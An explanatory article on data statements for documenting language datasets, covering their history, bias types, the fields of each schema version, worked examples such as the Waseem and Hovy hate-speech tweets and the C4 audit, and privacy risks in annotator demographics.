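# Data Statements for Documenting Datasets: What to Record and Whether It Makes AI Systems Fairer

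## What a data statement is and why it was proposed

A data statement is a structured description of a dataset that records why its creators chose the contents, whose language or data it holds, who labelled it and under what conditions. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed the format for the branch of computing that builds software to handle human language, such as translators, speech recognisers and chatbots. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. Data statements are one kind of dataset documentation, which is any written account of a dataset's origin, contents and limits.

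### Datasets and the people behind them

In language work, a dataset is a collection of speech, signing or writing, often with labels. A system derives its behaviour from training data, and developers measure its performance on test data, which are examples held back from training. Bender and Friedman point out that the make-up of the training data affects how the system works once people use it, while the make-up of the test data limits what anyone can learn about its performance. For example, a speech recogniser tested only on adults may score highly even if it fails on children's speech.

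Annotations are the labels that people or programs add to the raw data. They may mark a word as a noun or a verb, or a whole tweet as sarcastic. Some already exist, such as the star rating on a review, which researchers may use as a measure of the reviewer's opinion.

A language user is a person whose speech, writing or signing is in the dataset. The first version of the format used the word "speaker", even for written text. An annotator labels or transcribes the data. A curator decides which data go in by picking documents, writing search terms or choosing whom to interview. Researchers discuss curators less than the other two roles. One of Bender and Friedman's examples, a set of hate-speech labels for about 19,000 tweets, includes all three. The language users were the holders of more than 1,500 Twitter accounts, whom nobody had asked about their age or background. The annotators were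 1,065 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 16 experts recruited for their understanding of feminism. The curators were the researchers who chose the search terms, which largely determined the kinds of hate speech in the collection.

### Three kinds of bias

Bender and Friedman took their definition of bias from a 1996 paper by Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who applied the word to computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". Both adverbs matter. Random mistakes are not bias in this sense, and neither is a regular difference in treatment that leads to no unfair result. (Machine learning researchers also use "bias" for the built-in constraints on what an algorithm can learn, with no suggestion of unfairness.)

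Pre-existing bias comes from society, and a system learns it from its data. In 2017, Speer found an example in a program that estimated how favourable restaurant reviews were. It scored reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. The program represented each word as a list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of Web text. In that text, "Mexican" tended to occur near words with negative associations.

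Technical bias comes from design decisions that look neutral, such as the order in which an algorithm processes data. A program that goes through job applications alphabetically and stops after ten good ones would favour applicants named Abbott over those named Young, though nobody intended it.

Emergent bias appears when people apply a system built for one population to another. For example, speech recognisers work better for speakers who resemble the people in the training data.

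Data statements mainly address pre-existing and emergent bias. Someone about to deploy a system can use them to compare the people in its training data with the people it will serve, and so catch emergent bias early. They also help diagnose pre-existing bias. Knowing that the restaurant program's word lists came from general Web text was key to explaining why it rated Mexican restaurants lower. The original format covered technical bias only slightly. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a later revision that expanded a field on recording quality to include other capture problems, such as errors in scanned text.

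### What Bender and Friedman proposed

Bender and Friedman's case for data statements starts from the premises that language data will always carry some of society's biases and that no design can make a system immune to emergent bias. They reasoned that developers and users therefore at least need to know what is in the data, so that they can work out the likely effects.

In 2018, papers that introduced a dataset usually named the language, gave the source of the text and described the labelling process carefully. They very rarely described the people who had produced the language, and they tended to report only whether the annotators were experts or crowdworkers. Papers that only used a dataset gave even less detail. Surveys of two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

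Bender and Friedman modeled data statements on reporting practices in medicine and psychology. Reports of clinical trials, for example, describe the participants so that physicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Bender and Friedman proposed similar documentation for language data, based on a fixed list of fields (nine in 2018, 17 in the current version). The full statement would appear in papers that present a new dataset and in system documentation. Every paper that uses the data would include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

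Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to improve the science by encouraging more exact claims about how far a result generalizes beyond the people and texts that produced it. They also wanted to reduce harm to people whom a system serves badly or misrepresents. They warned against treating these aims as the same, since a system can answer accurately on its test data and still hurt people in use. With enough data statements to compare, they expected, researchers could also see which language communities had no data at all. McMillan-Major and Bender have since added that data statements can help people plan a dataset before they collect any data.

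Bender and Friedman made a limited claim for data statements, calling them "enabling infrastructure." They drew a comparison with accessible computers at work. Designers who build inaccessible computers shut disabled people out of jobs, but even when computers are accessible, employers still have to hire disabled people.

### The DiseaseAlert scenario

Their fullest illustration is a story about DiseaseAlert, an early warning system for infectious disease. Big U, a university hospital in the Upper Midwest of the United States, builds it with the university's computer scientists. The system scans local Twitter posts and alerts staff to illnesses going around, and patients do better as a result. Big U then releases the software free of charge, and City Hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. Big U helps install the system and sets it to draw on tweets from Abuja.

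Over time, City Hospital finds that the system misses local health trends and leads physicians to order unnecessary tests, and it complains that its reputation is suffering. Big U is puzzled because the same software still works well at home. After a long investigation, the developers trace the fault to a language-identification component they had not written, which first checks whether each tweet is in English. Its makers had trained it only on highly edited US and UK English, so it classifies many Abuja tweets, written in regional or non-standard varieties of English, as "not English", and the system discards most of the posts it should analyze.

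Bender and Friedman argue that if Big U had supplied data statements for every component, City Hospital's IT staff could have seen that the training text was very different from their local tweets. They could then have asked for a different component, or for the existing one to be retrained, before any physician relied on the system.

Big U, City Hospital and DiseaseAlert are all imaginary. Bender and Friedman used a technique called a value scenario, in which designers imagine a technology in wide use over a long period and consider who gains and who loses. They described their scenarios as plausible but "not predictive", and said that nobody could test the effects of data statements in advance because they would emerge only through practice. One of the other scenarios ends badly, with fewer papers from under-represented regions after a conference makes data statements compulsory.

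The DiseaseAlert story also makes its point partly because it was written with documentation as the missing piece. Big U could have caught the same fault without a data statement, by running the component on a few hundred Abuja tweets and counting how many it discarded. But a data statement might have given somebody a reason to run that check.

In 2018, Bender and Friedman wrote two data statements for existing datasets, showing that it could be done. They estimated that the work takes two to three hours once the information is available. Six years later, McMillan-Major and colleagues still listed as an open research question what evidence there is that data statements and related formats reduce bias.

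### Related formats

Several groups proposed similar documents at about the same time, and much of the research on dataset documentation concerns these relatives.

- **Datasheets.** Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal they first posted in 2018, borrowed from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of specifications, and wrote a general-purpose set of questions for datasets of any kind.
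- **Dataset nutrition labels.** Food packaging was the model for Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, who wanted a quick, standardized overview that a developer could check before building a model.
- **Data cards.** Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, developed their structured summaries with 12 teams inside a large technology company, and put the emphasis on serving readers with very different levels of expertise.
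- **Healthsheets.** After interviewing 21 experts, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), in *Healthsheet*, adapted the datasheet to health data, where questions such as who qualified for a clinical study weigh heavily.

A result about one documentation format is at best weak evidence about another, because the formats differ in content and length. A datasheet includes a question about whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, such as age groups. A data statement describes the variety of each language, the characteristics of the people who produced the text and, separately, the characteristics of those who labelled it. An engineer who gives up on a long datasheet might well read a 60-word summary.

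### The chain of effect

A document can make a system fairer only through a series of steps, each of which can fail. The table lists these steps in order, using the DiseaseAlert story as the example.

| Step | In the DiseaseAlert story | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone records the facts | The component's makers state that they trained it on edited US and UK English | Audits of what datasets and papers report |
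| Someone reads them | City Hospital's IT staff open the data statement | Interviews and surveys of people who use datasets |
| Someone acts on them | The staff ask for another component | Studies of the choices people make with and without documentation |
| The system changes | The new component keeps Abuja's tweets | Experiments that vary the data and measure a model's errors |
| Outcomes change for people | Patients in Abuja get the right tests | Comparisons of errors or benefits between groups in real use |

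Success at one step is little evidence that the last will succeed, because the chain can fail at any step in between. Suppose each of the five steps succeeds four times in five, an invented figure, provided the one before it has succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds 0.8⁵ of the time, or about one time in three.

A design argument such as DiseaseAlert gives reasons to expect an effect, and a panel of experts can agree on what documentation should contain, but neither tests any of the steps. Laws and publishing rules support the first step by requiring people to record information, but they don't establish whether anyone reads it.

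Audits are the most direct way to check what dataset papers record. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026) checks whether papers from 2018 to 2025 report the number of annotators, how they were recruited and trained, and the annotators' gender and nationality. However, a completed data statement can still hide a problem. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines XTREMESPEECH, a collection that covers four countries and four languages and has a full data statement. Agreement between annotators for the Kenyan part was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The data statement gave one set of answers for the whole collection, so readers could not tell from it that the Kenyan part was so much weaker.

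Whether people read a data statement and act on it depends on their situation as well as on the document. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers disclosure rules for AI companies rather than data statements in particular, names three conditions for public disclosure to work: the audience must understand it, have alternatives to turn to, and put enough pressure on companies to change what they do. Food labelling in the United States shows how the last condition can fail. After producers had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting it was less risky than leaving it off the label.

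Model experiments are relevant to only part of the fourth step. They usually measure the group error gap, which is the difference in a system's error rate between two groups of people. If a recogniser gets 5% of one group's words wrong and 20% of another's, the gap is 15 percentage points. An experiment can show that the gap shrinks when the training data include more of the second group, which makes the composition of the data worth recording. It does not show that a document ever led a developer to change the data. For the last step, researchers need a fairness outcome from systems in use, meaning a measured difference between groups in a system's errors or benefits.

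The chain can also be shorter than in the table, because the first reader of a data statement or datasheet is the person writing it. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to reflect as they answered the questions, and to change course if the answers troubled them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues report that researchers found several thousand duplicate books and a marked skew towards certain genres when they wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies have used to train language models.

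## The fields of a data statement, and what the curation rationale must say

A data statement's schema, the fixed list of fields, largely determines which facts the writer records and therefore what readers can learn from it. The first of the schema's three versions, by Bender and Friedman (2018), had nine fields. Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) expanded the list to 15 in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, and McMillan-Major and Bender expanded it to 17 in 2024.

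All three versions include the curation rationale, which covers what data the curators included and how and why they selected it. It is often the best clue to what a system trained on the data can and can't do.

### The nine original fields

Besides the curation rationale, the 2018 schema had five fields about language and the people who produce or label it. For language variety, writers give a standard code and a description in words. The code "en-US" means US English, which still includes many dialects, so a writer might add that the speakers come from Palo Alto, California. Two fields describe the demographics of the language users and the annotators. "Speech situation" covers the time and place, whether people spoke, signed or wrote, whether they edited their words, and whom they were addressing. The audience matters because people talk differently to friends, strangers, children and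 machines. "Text characteristics" covers genre and topic.

The other three fields are simpler. "Recording quality" is for equipment and background noise, and "Other" is for anything that fits nowhere else. A provenance appendix reproduces the data statements of any older datasets the new one draws on.

### The 2020 workshop

Bender and Friedman had tried their fields on only two datasets. To see how other people would use them, McMillan-Major and colleagues ran a three-day online workshop in May 2020. Thirty-eight practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets, including Twitter posts, biomedical text and proverbs. Just over half of the datasets were in varieties of English, and the others were in languages such as Basque, Javanese and Yoruba.

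The participants wrote data statements in small groups, with one person drafting and another asking questions about the dataset. They covered four fields on the first day and five on the second, and reviewed one another's drafts. On the last day they discussed what should change. Two of the researchers then searched the drafts for places where the schema had caused difficulty.

Some of the trouble came from putting the curation rationale first, which led participants to fill it with general introductions to their datasets. Version 2 puts it third, after a header and a short summary. Other fields were too narrow. People with translation data had to describe at least two languages, and some participants used "recording quality" for problems unrelated to recording equipment, such as broken links to online data. Version 2 renames that field "capture quality" and broadens it to cover all such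 problems.

The workshop led to seven new fields. Participants suggested five of them: preprocessing, limitations, metadata, disclosure and ethical review, and a glossary. The researchers added the header and the summary after studying the drafts. They also merged "speech situation" with "text characteristics", leaving 15 fields in total.

McMillan-Major and colleagues then compared the new draft with datasheets, question by question. They chose datasheets partly because industry researchers had developed them and might have noticed things that academics had missed. If a datasheet question had no counterpart in the draft, they either found a place for it or ruled it out of scope, for example because ethics paperwork would cover it. The comparison added no fields but changed the instructions for five, including the curation rationale.

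The workshop is fairly good evidence that people outside the original team can fill in the fields, and it exposed gaps that the two earlier examples had not. But the participants had signed up to write data statements, and most had similar academic training. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that their work mainly addresses people who create datasets. They did not test whether, for example, a hospital's IT staff could find what they needed in the finished documents.

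### What version 3 added

Many of the changes in version 3 came from communities whose languages researchers study. McMillan-Major (2023), in *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, analysed ethical guidelines and licences from Indigenous and deaf communities on several continents, and labelled the sentences by the principle they expressed, such as precaution or respectful relationships. More than half of the documents recommended practices that support a community's right to make its own decisions. When Bender also labelled four of the documents, agreement between the two researchers was only 0.37 out of a possible 1, which McMillan-Major attributed to overlapping label descriptions.

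The resulting toolkit, McMillan-Major's *Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources (C3DAR)* (2023), has 17 fields that researchers and communities can use to plan a dataset together. It combined version 2 with lessons from the community guidelines and further topics from datasheets. McMillan-Major and Bender then refined this work into version 3.

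Version 3 has two fields that version 2 lacked. "Distribution" covers who may have the dataset and on what terms. McMillan-Major and Bender advise curators to explain these terms when asking people for consent, and to work out the licence with the community if the data have cultural value. "Maintenance" covers who looks after the dataset, how to report errors, and how long the curators will keep people's data. Version 2 put licences and lists of known errors under "metadata".

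Version 3 also covers signed languages more fully. It replaces "speaker" with "language user", and the guide now warns that blurring faces to protect privacy can remove part of the language from a signed video.

| Field in version 3 | What the writer records | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Header | Names, dates and version numbers for both the dataset and the data statement | New in version 2, to show who is responsible for which document |
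| 2. Executive summary | The main facts in 60 to 100 words | Version 1's short form, a field since version 2 |
| 3. Curation rationale | Purpose, contents and reasons for selection | Version 1 |
| 4. Documentation for source datasets | Links to documentation for the datasets it draws on | Version 1's provenance appendix |
| 5. Language varieties | A code and a description for each variety | Version 1 |
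| 6. Language user demographic | Who produced the language | Version 1, as "speaker demographic" |
| 7. Annotator demographic | Who labelled or transcribed it | Version 1 |
| 8. Linguistic situation and text characteristics | Time, place, audience, genre and topic | Two fields in version 1 |
| 9. Preprocessing and data formatting | Changes to the raw data, and technical details of filters | New in version 2, because such changes can affect a system's performance |
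| 10. Capture quality | Problems in recording or collecting the data | Version 1's "recording quality", widened |
| 11. Limitations | Problems that the creators could not fully solve | New in version 2, to help readers judge whether the data suit their use |
| 12. Metadata | Links to annotation guidelines and quality scores | New in version 2, because a data statement may be a reader's way in to the dataset |
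| 13. Disclosure and ethical review | Funding, consent, pay and conflicts of interest | New in version 2, because funders may influence what goes in |
| 14. Distribution | Who can get the dataset, and on what terms | New in version 3 |
| 15. Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how it will change | New in version 3 |
| 16. Other | Anything that fits nowhere else | Version 1 |
| 17. Glossary | Definitions of technical and cultural terms | New in version 2, to help readers outside the field |

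Data statements in the older formats remain in use, and Bender and colleagues describe version 1 statements as still valuable. If one of these statements lists no limitations, the dataset may still have some, because the 2018 schema had no field for limitations. In any version, writers should say when they don't know something, such as the ages of the people in the data.

### Two lengths, and when to write them

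Bender and Friedman called the full data statement the long form. The short form is a 60-to-100-word summary that should link to it. Because even a short summary takes up space in a paper, they proposed that journals and conferences not count it toward page limits.

In version 2, the short form became the executive summary. It must include at least one sentence on the curation rationale, the languages, and figures such as the size of the dataset. A writer can meet this minimum without mentioning the people who produced or labelled the data, which is a weakness if many readers see only the summary.

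Bender and colleagues had suggested using the fields as a checklist when designing a dataset. In Version 3, McMillan-Major and Bender go further and recommend drafting as much of the data statement as possible before collecting any data, then revising the draft as the plans change. They also reworded the questions so that curators could answer them at the start of a project. For example, "Why was this dataset created?" became "What is the intended purpose of this dataset?"

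They argue that creators who wait until publication may have forgotten why they made their choices, and that an early draft may take less work overall. An early draft can also improve the dataset. For example, curators who write down that they want speakers of all ages may notice that all their volunteers are students while there is still time to recruit other people. But if nobody updates the draft, the published data statement may describe the dataset its creators planned rather than the one they built. To prevent this, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend revising the statement often and finishing the summary and the curation rationale last.

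### What the curation rationale covers

In 2018, the instructions for the curation rationale were a single question about which texts the curators had included and what their goals were in selecting them. Later versions add questions about the dataset's purpose, how it is organised and what counts as one item in it (a single tweet, for example, or a whole conversation).

The source shows what kinds of language a system was trained on. A speech recogniser trained on radio news has learned mostly from prepared speech, so it may perform poorly when people interrupt each other. If the dataset mixes news with talk shows, the writer should also give the share of each and explain why both are included.

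Search terms show what the curators could have found. Someone who collects complaints about a bank by searching for the word "complaint" will miss every customer who writes only that the app is broken, and a system trained on the results may miss them too.

Filters remove some of the data that the source or search supplied. McMillan-Major and Bender ask writers to list each filter in the curation rationale, with the reason for choosing it, and to put the technical details under "preprocessing". A reader who has both the reason and the details can judge whether the filter suited its purpose. For example, a rule that deletes very short messages may remove a lot of spam, but it also removes messages from people who write briefly.

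Curators may exclude material for other reasons, such as confidentiality. Bender and Friedman's second example from 2018 is a data statement for 49 video interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, and it records these exclusions precisely. Interviewees could remove anything confidential or misspoken, and they removed two words in total. One interview and part of another were still sealed when Bender and Friedman wrote the data statement. Readers can tell from this record that almost nothing is missing from the released interviews.

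Sub-selection means keeping or labelling only part of what the curators gathered. A random selection should resemble the rest, but if the curators picked the clearest cases, a system will probably score better on the dataset than on ordinary material.

The purpose helps a reader interpret the other choices. For example, curators who want to study a rare disease may deliberately include many patients who have it. Their dataset may be good for learning to recognise the disease, but it's useless for estimating how common it is.

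### The hate-speech tweets

Bender and Friedman's other 2018 example describes the labels for about 19,000 tweets. Waseem and Hovy (2016) collected most of the tweets for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, a study of which features of a tweet help software detect racism and sexism.

According to the data statement, the researchers first asked feminist Facebook groups for search terms. They read the tweets these terms brought up and added more terms from the tweets and from their own intuition. They also collected the tweets of some people who used the terms often. Waseem and Hovy's paper doesn't mention the Facebook groups, so the record of that step might have been lost without the data statement.

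The final list had 17 terms. It included slurs, but also "immigrant", "race card" and "MKR", which stands for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking competition. Waseem and Hovy included it because the programme often prompted sexist tweets about its female contestants. About 23% of the tweets covered by the data statement were reactions to the programme.

The search terms affected what software could learn from the collection. Waseem and Hovy trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label each tweet as racist, sexist or neither based on short runs of characters. The run "kat", the name of one of the contestants, was among those that counted most strongly towards sexism. "Kat" and "#mkr" were also among the ten most frequent words in tweets labelled sexist. Treating Kat's name as a sign of sexism was useful in this collection, but elsewhere it might count towards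 labelling a birthday message to another Kat as sexist.

The classifier's strongest indicators of racism were mostly fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim", even though Waseem and Hovy had anticipated part of this problem. Their search also brought in harmless tweets that used the same words, including one that argued against banning Muslims from entering a country, so that the classifier would have examples of both racist and harmless uses.

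All 1,972 tweets labelled racist came from nine accounts, while the 3,383 labelled sexist came from 613. A classifier trained on these tweets could therefore have learned to detect the writing habits of nine people rather than racism in general.

The classifier's test score couldn't reveal these problems. Waseem and Hovy split the tweets into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. It scored about 74 out of 100 on F1, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the relevant tweets it finds. But the test tweets came from the same search as the training tweets, so Kat's name was a useful clue in both. Waseem and Hovy also don't report keeping each account's tweets in one part. If they didn't, the same nine people would appear in both training and testing.

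The 2018 data statement gives readers some of the facts they need to foresee this, but they have to put those facts together themselves. The curation rationale explains the search, and a footnote lists all the search terms. Bender and Friedman used a footnote to spare readers the slurs, but recommended including the terms in the main text of a standalone data statement. The share of tweets about the cooking programme appears under "speech situation", and the focus on Islam under "text characteristics".

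The data statement also doesn't mention that nine accounts sent all the racist tweets in the main collection, or that Waseem and Hovy retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled only 16,914 of them, about one in eight. Their paper gives both totals but doesn't explain how they chose which tweets to label, although the field's original question covered sub-selection.

The short form, at 71 words, leaves out even more. It describes the tweets as "selected to contain a high prevalence of hate speech" without mentioning the search terms or the television programme. Somebody who read only the short form would have no reason to expect trouble with the name Kat.

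### A weak and a strong rationale

A weak rationale for Waseem and Hovy's collection might read:

> This dataset contains English tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. It supports research on the automatic detection of hate speech.

Both sentences are true, but they would fit almost any collection of this kind. A stronger version, based on the published facts, might read:

> The curators built this dataset to test which features of a tweet help software detect racism and sexism. Each item is one tweet. In late 2015, they searched Twitter for the 17 terms listed below, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking programme whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They also collected tweets from a few accounts that used the terms often, and removed tweets that were not in English. They retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914, but there is no record of how they chose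 which ones to label. About 32% of the labelled tweets are marked racist or sexist. This share reflects the search, not how common such tweets are on Twitter. All the tweets labelled racist come from nine accounts, and most of them concern Islam. No search term concerned sexual orientation or disability.

The stronger version is still short, and most of it would have taken no extra research at the time. A company that wants to moderate a gaming forum could see from it that the data offer little help with homophobic abuse, and that it needs to test the classifier on its own users' posts first. Readers would also learn from the sentence about the missing record not to assume that the labelled tweets are a random sample.

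### When filters do the choosing

Curators of very large web datasets can't choose texts one by one. They often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and use programs to discard most of it. Some filtering is unavoidable because the archive contains a great deal of menu text, computer code, repetition and pornography. Most of the curators' decisions are therefore in the filters, and a rationale that names only the source omits them.

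C4, which Google researchers built from pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019, is a well-studied early example. The researchers published their rules and explained many of them. For instance, they deleted every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in ordinary writing. They also deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscene and offensive words.

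In 2021, Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They found that Google's patent archive had contributed more text than any other website, which few people would have guessed from the description of C4 as cleaned-up web text. In a sample of the pages that the word list had removed, only about 31% belonged to groups of mainly sexual pages. Many of the others were about subjects such as medicine, science or law.

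Dodge and colleagues estimate that the word list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only about 6% of pages in English associated with white speakers. They used a program to estimate dialect from word choice, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

C4's creators had published the rule, so a careful reader could have predicted that it would delete some harmless pages, such as advice on sexual health. It took an audit to find out how many pages it deleted and whose they were. Dodge and colleagues therefore argued that documentation should cover the excluded text as well as the included text. The data statement schema has no question about excluded text. Writers list their filters and the reasons for them, and they can mention side effects under "limitations", but they can complete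 every field without examining what they removed.

The Common Pile, an open training corpus that Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released in June 2025, is a useful test of the field on more recent data. Its main documentation is a research paper, not a data statement, but the paper answers most of the same questions. It clearly states the corpus's purpose, which is to find out whether developers can train a capable language model using only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. The paper describes 30 sources, totalling eight terabytes of text, and defines what counts as an open licence. It explains that the curators avoided some text that looked open because people sometimes attach an open licence to work they don't own. It also describes filters for language, quality, scanning errors and toxic content, which vary by source.

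A reader can infer a good deal about whose language the corpus contains from the licence rule. The books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. US government documents are included because federal law puts them in the public domain, and research papers and computer code because their authors often choose open licences. The corpus is therefore likely to have plenty of writing by officials, academics, programmers and long-dead novelists, and much less everyday conversation than the open web. But a reader can't tell from the description of the toxicity filter whose writing it removed. Someone would have to examine the deleted text, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

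## Demographic information about language users and annotators

The curation rationale records how curators chose the text, and the two demographic fields describe the people who produced and labelled it. The demographic fields are hard to fill in because they require personal details that people may not want to give and that curators of web text usually can't get.

### What the fields ask for

People's language varies with who they are. In the 1960s, the linguist William Labov found that sales staff in an expensive New York department store pronounced the "r" in "fourth floor" more often than staff in a cheap one. Bender and Friedman drew on this line of research to choose the attributes for the 2018 schema, and McMillan-Major and Bender kept them in version 3 with a few changes.

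| Attribute | Why it matters for language | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Vocabulary and pronunciation change between generations, and young children are still learning to talk | Both |
| Gender | Pitch, pronunciation and word choice differ on average, and people use these differences to express who they are | Both |
| Race or ethnicity | Communities develop their own varieties, such as African American English | Both |
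| Socioeconomic status | Pronunciation and grammar vary with social class, as in Labov's department stores | Both |
| First language | Its sounds and grammar carry over into languages that a person learns later | Both |
| Proficiency | Learners use fewer words and constructions, and may miss a joke or an insult | Both |
| Disordered speech or signing | Conditions such as dysarthria, in which poor muscle control slurs speech, change how words sound | Language users |
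| Relevant training | A trained linguist may label a sentence differently from a crowdworker | Annotators |
| Number of people | The habits of a few people can dominate a small group's data | Both |

The 2018 schema asked for a "native language" and said nothing about proficiency. It also mentioned disordered speech but not disordered signing.

Data statements record annotators' demographics because background affects what people notice in the language they label. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works. A transcriber who doesn't know the construction may "correct" it to "he is working", and a speech recogniser trained on the transcript will learn the mistake. After reviewing 220 speech datasets and 178 studies, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) added questions about speech to the datasheet in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical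 Decision-Making*. One study they cite traced more than 15% of speech recognition errors to flawed transcripts. They therefore advise curators to recruit annotators who know the dialects in the recordings.

The annotator field also covers whoever wrote the labelling guidelines, because the guidelines affect every label. If people had different roles, such as interviewer and interviewee, the data statement's writer describes each group separately.

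These patterns are averages, and many people don't fit them. A developer can learn from a data statement that nobody over 60 contributed to a dataset, but needs an experiment to find out how much worse the system works for that age group.

### Self-reported, estimated and unknown values

Demographic values can be self-reported or estimated from other evidence, such as a survey or a first name. McMillan-Major and Bender want writers to state which they are using, since "60% women" is much weaker evidence if a program inferred gender from names.

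Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommend self-reports for speech data because a wrong label can hurt the person it describes and can also spoil a fairness test. An invented example shows how. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of men's words wrong and 20% of women's. A program then guesses each speaker's gender and puts one man in five and one woman in five in the wrong group. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and the program's mistakes have nothing to do with how well the recogniser works, the measured error rates are:

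- "Men": 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%
- "Women": 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

The gap in error rates between the groups now appears to be 9 percentage points instead of 15, although the recogniser hasn't improved. Names are also an unreliable guide to gender. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and no name shows that someone is non-binary.

When curators can't ask language users about their demographics, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend citing surveys of a larger population rather than guessing about individuals. For a dataset of Wikipedia articles, for example, curators could cite a survey of editors' gender identities. This avoids labeling individuals, but it works only if the people in the dataset resemble those surveyed.

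Nobody had asked the people who posted the hate-speech tweets about themselves, so Bender and Friedman relied on general information about Twitter users and the curators' impressions of the tweets. They concluded that most of the language users were probably white. But the general information probably doesn't describe this group well, because a search for slurs and a cooking programme is unlikely to find typical Twitter users. For gender and socioeconomic status, Bender and Friedman reported only that they had no direct information.

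McMillan-Major and Bender want writers to state gaps in demographic information openly rather than skip documentation because of them. A blank entry could mean that nobody asked, that the annotators declined to answer, or that the writer overlooked the question. If the entry is "unknown", a developer at least knows that the data statement can't settle whether the dataset suits a particular group, and that testing is necessary.

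Bender and Friedman's data statement for the Rwanda tribunal interviews handles missing demographic information well. It lists as unknown both the interviewees' native languages and the interpreters' age, gender and native languages. Their hate-speech data statement has a small lapse, as its income figures account for only 14 of the 16 expert annotators, without explanation.

Vague wording can also hide missing demographic information. In *The ComMA Dataset V0.2*, Kumar, Nandi and colleagues (2021) collected more than 15,000 social media comments in Meitei, Bangla, Hindi and English, and labelled them for aggression and several kinds of bias. They say in their data statement that they can't identify the commenters beyond their language, but that the commenters could be of any age, gender, religion or caste. A hurried reader might mistake this for a claim that the commenters are diverse.

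A weakness of "unknown" is that a curator can easily write it whether they had no way of asking or could have asked but didn't. A short reason would help, such as "unknown, because we collected public posts and did not contact the account holders".

### How small groups can identify a person

Demographic details can reveal who somebody is, even without a name. In the annotator field of the hate-speech data statement, for example, Bender and Friedman published much more about the 16 experts, all aged between 20 and 40, than about the 1,065 crowdworkers, for whom they had only the country of residence.

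| Attribute | Published totals for the 16 experts |
|---|---|
| Gender | 13 women, 3 men |
| Ethnicity | 11 white European, 2 East Asian, 2 Middle East/Turkey, 1 South Asian |
| Native language | 12 Danish, 1 Danish/English, 1 Turkish/Danish, 1 Arabic/Danish, 1 Swedish |
| Income level | 5 upper lower class, 7 middle class, 2 upper middle class |

These are separate totals, so a reader can't tell which income goes with which ethnicity. A cross-tabulation, which counts the people with each combination of attributes, would reveal that. In a table of ethnicity by income, the South Asian row would count only one person, so anyone who knew that expert could learn their income level.

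Each extra attribute makes the problem worse. Two genders, four ethnic groups, five language entries and three income levels give 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 120 combinations for only 16 people. Many of the experts would be the only person with their combination.

Even the separate totals can help someone identify an expert. Fifteen of the 16 experts are native Danish speakers, so the South Asian expert very probably is too. According to the data statement, the experts had learned about race and gender through years of activism and personal research. Probably few feminist activists are South Asian, under 41 and native speakers of Danish. An acquaintance might recognise the expert and learn that they had labelled hate speech, which could attract abuse.

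Leaving out the South Asian total wouldn't help, because a reader could recover it by subtraction (16 − 11 − 2 − 2 = 1). The writer could instead merge the three smallest groups into "5 experts of other backgrounds". No expert would then be the only member of a group, but readers would no longer know whether any expert might have had first-hand experience of abuse against South Asians.

Ranges are a compromise that McMillan-Major and Bender recommend when there are few participants or the community is small. Here, the writer could list each of the three groups as "fewer than five". Five people can't make up three groups of two or more, so a reader could still work out that at least one group has a single member, but not which one.

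McMillan-Major and Bender also recommend describing the dataset as a whole instead of attaching details to individuals. In their data statement, Kumar and colleagues instead profile each of eight annotators separately, listing age, gender, religion, regional community, city, education and languages. Six profiles also include political leanings. The paper names the curators and thanks several people for help with annotation, so some readers could probably match profiles to names.

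Kumar and colleagues disclosed these details because, they argue, annotators' social position and politics affect what they see as aggressive. The details are useful because the curators had looked for comments attacking women and religious minorities, especially Muslims, and the profiles show that the four people who labelled the Hindi and English comments were all Hindu men.

But one sentence could have given readers the same information: "Four Hindu men aged 25 to 32 labelled the Hindi and English comments." It leaves out their cities, degrees and politics, but it still reveals each man's religion, because summarizing a group doesn't hide a trait that every member shares.

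Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) were more cautious in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. Their dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 German examples designed to fool software that detects hate speech. They recruited the seven original annotators at their university, and they report separate totals for each characteristic, with ages grouped into ten-year bands. Yet one annotator is non-binary, one has a PhD and one is in their thirties, and a colleague might guess that the last two are the same person.

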